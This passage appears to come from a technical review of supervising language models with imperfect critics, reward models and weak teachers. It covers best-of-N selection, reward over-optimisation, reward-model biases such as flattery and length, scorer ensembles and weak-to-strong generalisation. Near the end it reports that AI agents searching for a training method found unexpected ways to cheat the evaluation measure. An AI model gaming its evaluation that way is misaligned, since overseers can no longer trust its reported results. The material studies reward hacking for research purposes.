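reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + λ · (share of revisions that are right)

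The second part counts only when the draft was wrong and the critic recognised this. The target writes eight revisions after each critique to estimate the share. Because this takes a lot of compute, Tang and colleagues trained with λ = 0 for 600 steps and then with λ = 1 for 300.

With this critic, Qwen's accuracy on the 2025 problems rose from 14.4% to 21.2%, and R1-Qwen's from 49.1% to 56.3%. But most of Qwen's gain didn't require the revision reward. A critic trained for all 900 steps only to give correct verdicts raised Qwen's accuracy to 19.6%, about three quarters of the full gain. For R1-Qwen, adding the revision reward made almost no difference on two of the three mathematics tests.

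So training on verdicts did produce useful critics with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. One likely reason is that the Qwen critic's output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens. A critic that works through the solution to reach its verdict can give the target more information than one that has learned what correct verdicts look like. More accurate verdicts also protect correct drafts, since the target revised only the answers that the critic rejected.

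*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards critics only for the revisions that follow their critiques, not for their verdicts. The target model writes five revisions after each critique, and a judge model compares each revision with the draft. The critique's reward is the share of comparisons that the revisions win, with ties counting as half. For comparison, the paper also trains critics on critiques that the same judge preferred when it compared the critiques themselves.

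With an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama critic, revisions beat the drafts in 75.8% of comparisons across five kinds of task. Training the critic on critiques the judge preferred lowered this to 72.9%, while training it on the results of revision raised it to 84.3%. Revision with no critique scored 72.6%, so the critic trained on preferred critiques added almost nothing.

People were also poor judges of which critiques would help. Human evaluators compared critiques from the two trained critics, then the resulting revisions. On factual questions, they slightly preferred the critiques from the critic trained on preferences, but they preferred the revisions based on the other critic's comments. According to Yu and colleagues, the preferred critiques analysed the draft more thoroughly but made vaguer suggestions.

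*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding only the revision left critics either too timid or too aggressive. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was right, the critic learned to leave answers alone, which protected right ones but repaired few wrong ones. When the reward was 1 for repairing a wrong answer and 0.2 for preserving a right one, the critic pushed for changes, and the target repaired more answers but also spoiled more. In both cases, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer and worse at recognising the other.

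They therefore trained the critic on verdicts first, then added the revision reward while keeping a smaller reward for verdicts. With 3-billion-weight models on MATH, this raised accuracy from 36.9% to 48.6%. The first stage alone gave 45.9%, and the second stage alone 47.6%. Drafting, criticising and revising also worked better than having the target write three times as many answers and take the most common one. Jin and colleagues left out this equal-compute comparison. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) similarly found that, for models that write web pages, training the critic on verdicts first and usefulness afterwards worked better than mixing the two from the start.

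Even plain imitation did well in Xi and colleagues' setting, raising accuracy on MATH to 44.2%. They selected critiques for imitation by whether the revision was correct, whereas Tang and colleagues selected theirs by the verdict. This may explain part of the difference, but Xi and colleagues also trained their target to follow critiques. On another test, AQuA, their imitation critic lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%.

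Creative writing has no correct answer to check against, so the critic's reward depends on another model's judgment. Kim and colleagues trained their critic on ratings by gpt-oss-120B, which was given the draft, the critique and the revision together. They checked the ratings against Claude Opus 4.8, and the two models picked the same best critique out of four for 89.5% of prompts. This agreement makes it less likely that the ratings reflect a quirk of one judge, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

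### What the reviser can use

Kim and colleagues also tested whether enlarging the critic or the reviser helps more. In five comparisons, they replaced an 8-billion-weight critic with one of 32 or 70 billion and kept the target the same. In four others, they gave the same draft and critique to a larger reviser. On a 10-point scale, a larger critic added an average of 0.09 points to the improvement in the text, and a larger reviser added 0.39.

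A larger model would probably improve a small model's draft even without a critique, so part of the reviser's advantage may not come from responding to criticism. The ratings of how well the revision followed the critique are more informative. They rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points with a larger reviser. With a larger critic, they barely changed for three of the targets and fell for the other two, although a judge rated the larger critics' comments as better every time.

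One case concerned a story about martial arts and calligraphy. The 8B critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a bigger role, and the 8B target did most of this. The 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue, but the target adopted only a few isolated pieces. It scored 3.50 for following the 32B critique, compared with 8.75 for the 8B critique. Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such failures are, but it does suggest that a smaller critic's requests may be easier to carry out.

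Critics can also adapt to a particular target. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the same critic, each with a different target model, and used their critiques to improve Qwen3-8B's training. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the one trained with a 4B model and 2.29 for the one trained with a 3B model.

Even excellent critiques leave many errors uncorrected. In *Feedback Friction*, the strongest targets scored 15 to 25 percentage points lower on AIME than they could have by using all the feedback. The researchers had another model classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong after ten attempts. In 63% to 100% of cases, depending on the test and the version of Claude, the feedback was clear and accurate and Claude had failed to apply it. Neither the target's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject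 explained this. Discarding answers that the target had already tried improved the results but did not close the gap.

These models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond better to criticism. Developers can also train the target to do so. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards a model based on how its answer changes after criticism, and counts correcting a wrong answer separately from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

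A stronger reviser may also benefit less from a critic. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions with and without a comment that identified the fault. In drafts with planted faults, a small model fixed 42.7% without the comment and 77.9% with it. A large model fixed 86.3% without it and 95.6% with it. Since the large model found most of the faults on its own, a weak critic can help it only with the rest, which may be the hardest for the critic to see.

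### Training the target on critiques

Running a critic takes extra compute on every request, so Jin and colleagues also tried to train its benefit into the target's weights, using a method they call on-policy critique distillation. The target writes eight answers to each training question, the weak model criticises each one, and the target revises them. A filter then keeps the critiques that seem to have helped.

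For each critique that passes, the target acts as its own teacher. The teacher is the target with the critique in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. Both go through the original draft token by token, and training reduces the difference between their predictions:

loss = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, d_<t) ‖ π(· | x, c, d_<t) )

Here d_<t is the draft up to token t, and KL is the same Σ p · ln(p/q) that Mguni and colleagues use as their loss, with the student's next-token probabilities as p and the teacher's as q. If the draft is about to divide by a variable and the critique recommends checking for zero, the teacher will give more probability to a sentence about that case, and the student learns to do the same without the critique. After each round, the improved target writes new answers and the critic comments on them.

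On IFEval, with the Phi models, the average accuracy of eight answers rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74% and ended at 68.69%. The critic had first been trained on 2,500 examples of instructions and good responses. On GPQA questions outside the Diamond set, Qwen3-1.7B-Base criticised Qwen3-4B-Base. Average accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67% in the sixth of ten rounds, then fell to 39.26% by the last. Pass@8 rose from 70.25% to a peak of 76.86% in the last round, so no single version of the model achieved both peaks. Choosing the best round by its score on the test questions also overstates the gain.

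The filter raises a bigger doubt about what the weak critic contributes. It keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. The first condition requires an answer key or some other reliable test. A useless critique can still meet it if the reviser happens to get the answer right, just as a plan could pass ExecTune's single trial by luck, and only the second check can remove such a critique.

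Jin and colleagues propose weak critics for supervising models on tasks where reliable labels are scarce, but this filter can't be used on questions that nobody can mark. They also don't report results for filtering the target's own critiques in the same way, so the gain may come more from the answer key than from the critic. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) has the same limitation, since Qwen3-8B gained 12.3 points on average by learning from a weaker model's revisions, but the weaker model made those revisions using critiques that drew on the correct answers.

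## Choosing among a model's answers with an imperfect scorer

A system can have the target write several complete answers and keep one, instead of asking for a revision. In best-of-N, the target writes N answers to the same request, a reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer.

Best-of-N can't do better than pass@N, and a rare answer may take many attempts to appear. If the target gives an answer 1% of the time, it needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of producing it. Developers with an answer key can measure the target's limits and the scorer's separately. If pass@N is 90% but best-of-N solves only 70% of problems, the target's limits account for 10 points of the shortfall and the scorer's for the other 20.

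### How the two limits multiply

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how good the chosen answer can be when the scorer makes mistakes. Each answer y has a true reward r(y), such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the scorer gives it a score s(y). The scorer's mean squared error is:

ε² = Σ_y π_target(y | x) · (s(y) − r(y))²

This is an average over the answers the target writes, so an error on a common answer counts more than the same error on a rare one.

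Huang and colleagues compare the pair with an ideal system that gives good answers. The coverage coefficient measures how far the target is from that system:

C = Σ_y π_ideal(y | x) · π_ideal(y | x) / π_target(y | x)

If the ideal system always gives the same good answer, and the target gives that answer with probability p, the sum has a single term and C = 1/p, so a low coefficient means good coverage.

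They proved that any method of choosing an answer, however many attempts it sees, can fall short of the ideal system's average true reward by at least:

¼ · √(C · ε²)

For any target and any selection method, there is some true reward, and some scorer with the stated error, for which the loss is at least this large. This is a worst case, and a particular scorer may do much better. The proof also requires C to be at least 16 and at most 1 divided by the probability of the target's rarest answer.

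| Probability of the good answer | C | ε | Lower bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1/25 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

Starting from the second row, either quadrupling the probability of the good answer or halving the scorer's error halves the bound. The two limits multiply because a rare answer has little effect on the scorer's average error. An answer with probability p adds only p times its squared error to ε², so the scorer can misjudge that answer by up to ε/√p, which equals √(C · ε²). With ε = 0.1, the scorer can be off by 0.4 on an answer with probability 1/16 and by 1 on an answer with probability 1/100.

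For example, suppose the target gives 100 different answers equally often, only one of them is right, and the scorer gives them all 0. The scorer is wrong by one point on one answer in 100, so ε = 0.1, but no selection method can find the right answer except by luck. A scorer that adds 0.1 to every true reward also has ε = 0.1, yet it always ranks the right answer first.

Developers can therefore lower the bound by improving either model. A perfect scorer removes it, although finding a rare answer still takes many attempts. Developers can also raise p by training the target or finding a better prompt. But this changes the target's answers, and a scorer trained on the old answers may be less accurate on the new ones, so ε can rise as C falls.

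The theorem doesn't apply to easier questions. If the target is right more than one time in 16, an ideal system that is always right can have a coefficient below 16. Best-of-N can still do badly on these questions, but for a different reason.

### Why more answers help and then hurt

Suppose a target's answers to a maths problem fall into three groups.

| Answer | Share of attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|
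| Right | 30% | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 69.9% | 0.5 |
| Wrong, but in a style that the scorer overrates | 0.1% | 0.9 |

Best-of-N returns a right answer if the attempts include at least one right answer and no overrated ones. This happens 30% of the time with one attempt, 96% with 10, 90% with 100, 37% with 1,000 and almost never with 10,000. Yet the overrated answers are so rare that they add less than 0.001 to ε².

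With a checker that only accepts or rejects answers, accuracy levels off at the checker's precision instead of collapsing. With best-of-N, the result depends only on the highest-scoring answers as N grows.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee for best-of-N has a term for each effect. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most:

C/N + √(N · ε²)

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a good answer becomes more likely to turn up, and the second grows because answers that the scorer overrates also become more likely. The best N balances the two terms and gives a bound of about the cube root of C · ε². If C · ε² is 0.001, the cube root is 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for the square root. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which no choice of N does substantially better.

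They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with small open models as targets. Each model wrote about 20,000 answers to every problem, and the researchers drew samples of different sizes from these answers. With OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion weights, as the scorer, accuracy rose with sample size at first and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers stayed high.

The table shows the change in accuracy at N = 8,192 relative to a single answer. A value of −12 means 12% fewer right answers. ArmoRM was the largest of the four scorers tested, and the pessimistic rule is the proposed remedy for the decline.

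| Target | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimistic | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12.10 | 4.15 | 63.69 | 53.19 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.35 | 5.20 | 30.49 | 29.66 |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.61 | 0.87 | 13.12 | 12.44 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.06 | 0.25 | 5.87 | 4.79 |

Replacing OASST with ArmoRM as the scorer turned a loss into a gain for all four targets, so OASST was clearly limiting the results. On one problem, with answers from another small target, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was lower than its highest score for a right one, so best-of-N would always choose correctly given enough attempts. ArmoRM differed from OASST in training as well as size, so its size may not explain the improvement.

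*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found the same pattern with OASST and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% by N = 512.

### Trusting high scores less

Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule gives each answer this probability:

π_target(y | x) · max(0, (s(y) − λ)/β)

Developers choose β, and a lower value means relying more on the scorer. The system estimates λ from the N answers so that the probabilities add up to 1. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, and gives the user the first one it accepts.

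This limits how much a high score can raise a rare answer's probability. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as it was from the target alone. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would reach at most 1.1%, whereas best-of-1,000 would return it 63% of the time if it had the top score. In the three-group example, with β = 0.05, λ is about 0.63 and the rule gives a right answer 99.5% of the time, no matter how large N is. With β = 0.0001, however, the rule would return only overrated answers.

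With the ideal β, the loss is at most a constant times √(C · ε²). This matches the lower bound except for the constant, so the rule stops the decline but leaves the joint limit in place. If the scorer gives 0 to all of 100 answers, the rule can't be used to identify the correct one either. The ideal β also depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know, so they have to tune β on questions with known answers.

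In the experiments, the rule turned the losses seen with OASST into small gains. With ArmoRM, it did slightly worse than best-of-N for most targets and clearly worse for Mistral, because caution gives up some gains when high scores are reliable.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes the simpler rule of returning a random answer from the top 1/M by score. In the three-group example, the top tenth would be 99% right answers and 1% overrated ones, so the pair would be right 99% of the time for any large N.

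Sriraman and Block measure success differently from the earlier paper, which Block also worked on. Many reward models learn only from comparisons between answers, so the size of their scores may mean little. They therefore use the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the target. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is about as good as any method can be, though it still gets worse if N is too large.

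The target's and the scorer's limits still multiply. A system that makes some answers M times as likely as the target does risks a loss of about M times the scorer's error rate on pairs of answers. To avoid that risk, it has to give up on the good answers that the target rarely writes.

Yu, Wu and Block lower each answer's score according to how unusual it seems. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on the target's typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the error. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512.

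But choosing by the penalty alone, without OASST's scores, gave 80.3% at N = 512. Most of the benefit therefore came from picking typical answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, adding the scores to the penalty cut accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%. Picking typical answers is a sensible defence against a poor scorer, but it's unlikely to find a good answer that the target seldom gives.

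Developers can also look for the best number of answers to generate (N). Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. Developers who have true rewards for a sample of answers can find any turning point with a simple search.

Their simulations also show that a fault in a small part of the scorer's range is enough to hurt best-of-N. In one, the scorer matched the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. With the fault limited to the top 5%, a softer selection rule still got about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. At N = 50, best-of-N picks from the top 5% of the target's answers 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), compared with 5% for a single attempt.

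### The 2022 scaling study

Researchers had measured this decline, known as reward over-optimisation, before these theories appeared. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers and used them as scorers. They could then check each answer a scorer chose against the large model's score, which they treated as the true score, without paying people to judge it.

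For best-of-N, the gain in true score followed this curve:

gain = d · (A − B · d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

A and B are constants for a given scorer. The gain peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to zero at d = A/B. The distance d grows slowly with N, from 2.4 at N = 1,000 to 3.2 at N = 60,000, the largest N tested.

Larger scorers led to higher true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, scorers of every size were hardly better than chance. Above that number, more data helped, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for its effect.

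They also compared targets with 1.2 and 6 billion weights, using the same scorer. The larger target gave better answers but gained less from selection. Its true score peaked at almost the same d, so the stronger target didn't let the developers push the scorer any further. The gap between the scorer's estimate and the true score was also almost the same. The comparison covers only two target sizes, and the true scores came from the large reward model, so the study can't detect that model's own errors about what people want.

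Gao and colleagues also showed that ordinary random noise doesn't explain the decline. Suppose a score is the answer's quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. For an answer whose score is t above average, the expected quality above average is:

t · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and scoring noise have equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average. Selection therefore improves quality less than it raises the score, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so quality keeps rising with the number of answers, N. Quality declines only if the noise has more extreme values or the scorer's errors depend on what the answer is like.

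### Biases that grow with N

Reward models make many errors of the second kind. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for several of these errors. To test for length bias, they had a model pad right answers to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The wrong answers averaged 184 words. An older reward model did no better than chance when the answers had normal lengths, but usually picked the right answer when it was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to avoid a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

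All five reward models also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with doubt expressed. Adding doubt to right answers lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly. The five models then preferred the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

A scorer may also favour a familiar style. Reward models are usually built from language models, and Fein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reward models rank answers from their own model family slightly higher. The researchers also tested whether an answer's reward correlated with how much more likely the answer was under one language model than under a panel of others. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but some pairs of reward model and language model had positive or negative correlations of 0.2 to 0.4.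 For those pairs, style would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked answers.

A model that scores its own answers highly may be biased, or the answers may be good. To separate these explanations, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from other models.

Human judges are biased too, but reward models' biases don't simply match theirs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of four reward models with those of people. They differed most on vague answers and jargon, with a mismatch of more than 50%, and least on structured formatting, at about 15%.

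Generating more answers makes such a bias stronger in the output. Suppose length and quality vary independently among the target's answers, both along bell curves, and the score is the quality plus half the length, each measured in standard deviations. If the standard deviation of length is 100 words, the chosen answers will be longer than the target's average by these amounts:

| N | Extra words | Gain in quality (standard deviations) |
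|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 69 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 112 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 2.90 |

Quality improves at the same time, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the bias. If the scorer favoured agreement with the user instead of length, the chosen answers would become steadily more flattering even though the target's own tendencies hadn't changed. If enough flattery reduces an answer's true quality, quality can eventually fall.

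Developers can try to remove a bias from the scorer. Fein and colleagues deleted the direction that corresponded to answer length in each reward model's internal activity. In a best-of-64 test on GSM8K, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length wasn't the main source of error there. The same method failed for agreement with the user, because deleting the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right.

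*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias from a scorer can make others matter more, because selection shifts towards whatever other superficial features raise the score. It cites experiments in which two methods of reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people wanted the longer answer.

### Averaging several scorers

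If scorers make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of the error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much. For J scorers whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the error of the average score has variance:

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With independent errors (ρ = 0), five scorers cut the variance to a fifth. If ρ is 0.5, they cut it only to 0.6 of the original, and no number of scorers can bring it below half. Even 100 such scorers reduce the variance slightly less than two independent ones would.

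The remaining error still matters more as the target writes more answers. If the errors have no extreme outliers, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v · ln N) on average, where N is the number of answers and v is the variance of the averaged error. This limit excludes any error that affects all answers to a request equally, since such an error can't change which answer is chosen. With σ² = 1, the limit for one scorer choosing among 100 answers is 3.0. Averaging five scorers with ρ = 0.5 lowers it to 2.4, but it rises to 3.3 if the target writes 10,000 answers.

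Scorers built from the same base model or trained on the same data are likely to share errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as the number of scorers grows, selecting answers by their average score approaches the best possible result only if the scorers' errors average out to zero. If the scorers share a bias, the selection approaches whatever that bias favours.

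*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result from using a group of evaluators to train a model rather than to select among its answers. The scores the group gave kept rising even after the model's true accuracy on GSM8K had begun to fall.

Disagreement between scorers isn't a reliable warning of error, because an error they all share doesn't make them disagree. If five scorers all give flattering answers one point too many, their scores look exactly as they would if flattering answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these two cases apart.

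To estimate the errors that scorers share, developers need an outside measure of quality, such as a test that a program must pass. If that measure is noisy, its noise looks like an error shared by all the scorers. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend comparing the scores with two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a judge that isn't one of the scorers. Noise that affects only one measure then cancels out, leaving an estimate of the actual shared errors.

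## Weak teachers and weak judges of stronger models

A teacher's mistakes, unlike a scorer's, can stay in the target's weights after training ends. Most teachers are stronger than their students, but people may one day have to train models more capable than themselves. For example, a reviewer who can't follow a million lines of generated code can't reliably label it safe or dangerous.

### The 2023 experiment

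That example comes from researchers at OpenAI, who studied the problem by using small models in place of the reviewer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to get a ceiling for its performance. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), later work usually follows the same three steps.

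The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Any PGR above 0 is weak-to-strong generalization.

The models were from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much compute as training the smallest. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when taught by a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40% with teachers closer to their own size. With the same chess teacher, larger students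 recovered less of the gap.

In the third task, the models learned to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, which is how developers train a reward model. The students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest to alignment, so the outlook is more worrying than the language scores suggest. The language questions may have been easier to teach. On many of them, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after full training, so they already knew most of what they needed.

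### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A student trained on wrong labels learns them to some extent. Burns and colleagues found that, in many cases, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 85%, then in every 100 questions the student repeats at least 15 of the teacher's 30 mistakes.

The repair and damage rates apply here too. If the student corrects half of this teacher's wrong labels and gets 5% of the correctly labelled questions wrong, its accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.05, or 81.5%.

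Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. But long training increased the copying. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the examples. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the reward task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

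A better remedy was to add a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. Training a series of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, worked better on chess but did not improve results on the reward task.

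### Later experiments

The largest gain since then came from having AI agents search for a better training method. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment with a teacher of 0.5 billion weights and a student of 4 billion, both Qwen models. Two researchers spent seven days on four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% for about $18,000.

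The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine agents each had access to an evaluation server, and that the gain vanished when Anthropic tried the method in production. Anthropic also reported that the agents found unexpected ways to cheat the measure. Computing the PGR requires correct labels, so an agent that keeps whatever raises the PGR is getting help from those labels, as the filter for weak critics' comments did. The 97% result shows that weak labels can bring out nearly all of a student's ability on one dataset, but not that anyone could find the right method without correct labels to test it on.

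*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a small mathematics expert to train a larger student model on mathematical problems only. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the student started out weaker than the expert, with 38.9 against 51.8, and rose to 56.5 after training. Plain distillation, in which the student learns to match the expert's predictions, also took it past the expert, to 54.4. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, plain distillation lowered the student's score from 26.3 to 25.9, while the paper's method raised it to 27.0. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that the student absorbed the expert's limitations, but 0.4 points is very weak evidence for that.

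### Why disagreement can guarantee a gain

A student that fits its teacher's labels perfectly has the same error as the teacher, so it can correct the teacher only if it is unable to reproduce some of the mistakes. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) formalized this as a bound for tasks where the answer is a number and the loss is squared error.

For each question, let g be the correct value, t the teacher's and s the student's, and let E be the average over questions. The teacher's error is E[(t − g)²], the student's is E[(s − g)²], and their disagreement, which the paper calls misfit, is E[(s − t)²]. Training finds the function closest to the teacher within the class of functions the student can learn.

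The bound needs two assumptions about this class. It must contain the correct function, and it must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in it. Now shift the student a fraction λ of the way towards the truth. Convexity keeps the shifted function in the class, and its disagreement with the teacher is:

E[(t − s − λ(g − s))²] = E[(t − s)²] − 2λ · E[(t − s)(g − s)] + λ² · E[(g − s)²]

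The student was already as close to the teacher as possible, so this can't be smaller than E[(t − s)²]. Therefore 2 · E[(t − s)(g − s)] is at most λ · E[(g − s)²]. This holds however small λ is, so E[(t − s)(g − s)] can't be positive. Expanding the teacher's error then gives:

E[(t − g)²] = E[(t − s)²] + E[(g − s)²] − 2 · E[(t − s)(g − s)]

The last term adds zero or more, so the teacher's error is at least the disagreement plus the student's error. In other words:

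student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.06, the student's error is at most 0.14.

The gain comes from teacher errors that the student can't copy. Suppose questions come in pairs that differ only in wording, and the correct value for both is 1. The teacher gives 1 to one version and 0 to the other, so its error is 0.5. The student's internal representation ignores the wording, so it has to give both versions the same value, and it gets closest to the teacher by giving each 0.5. Its disagreement with the teacher and its error are then both 0.25, exactly as the bound allows. But if the teacher gives 0 to both versions, the student can copy it perfectly and gains nothing.

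The two assumptions are in tension because a very flexible student is more likely to be able to represent both the truth and the teacher's mistakes. Disagreement with the teacher is a good sign only if the student has fitted the teacher as closely as it can, since a student that answers at random also disagrees a lot.

### Other losses and weaker assumptions

Language models usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) proves the same kind of bound for a family of losses that includes both. For cross-entropy, the disagreement is KL(student ‖ teacher), which is the Σ p · ln(p/q) used earlier, with p as the student's probabilities and q as the teacher's.

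Suppose the correct probability of "yes" is 0.9 for both versions of a question, and the teacher gives 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. The student that minimises this disagreement gives 0.75 for both. The teacher's average cross-entropy is 0.51 and the student's is 0.40. The difference, 0.11, is again exactly equal to the student's disagreement with the teacher.

The proof requires training with the student's probabilities first in the KL formula and the teacher's second, the reverse of the standard order. It also requires a convex class of models, which ordinary classifiers don't form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address the lack of convexity by averaging the outputs of many small classifiers on top of the strong model, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of classifiers grows. With about 100 classifiers, the measured gains followed the disagreement closely.

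Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped both assumptions at the price of an extra term. They average over many training runs, in which both the teacher and the student vary. For squared error, the bound becomes:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement + 2 · √(student's error) · D

D is the typical distance between the student and the average of all the teachers that could have produced it. If D is zero, the bound is the same as the earlier one. With the same 0.20 and 0.06 but D = 0.05, the guarantee weakens from 0.14 to about 0.18. Xu and colleagues prove that, in one simplified model of regression, D shrinks towards zero as the student gets larger while the disagreement doesn't, so a larger student is more certain to beat its teacher. Their analysis also favours students that make confident predictions,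 which is consistent with the success of the confidence term in 2023.

Developers can't tell from the bounds which teacher to use. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the choice depends on the part of a teacher's error that the student can represent. In the paper's example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The student can do worse than its teachers because it can't fully represent the truth.

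Li and Cai also construct two situations that look the same to anyone who sees only the questions, the teachers' labels and the trained students, however much unlabelled data they have. The student's error is 3 lower than the first teacher's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. To distinguish them, developers need some correct labels, as they do for errors that several scorers share, though often far fewer than they would need to train the student directly.

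### Questions with good neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the gain differently, for classification tasks. It calls an example good if the teacher labels it correctly and bad if the teacher mislabels it or gives no label. Each example has neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text.

The expansion condition requires bad examples to have enough good neighbours. Take any group that makes up a share u of the bad examples, where u is above some minimum. The group's neighbours must include more than a share c · u of the good examples. A student that rarely changes its answer between neighbours can't copy the mistakes in such a group without also getting many good examples wrong. Training discourages this copying because it would increase the student's disagreement with the teacher's labels.

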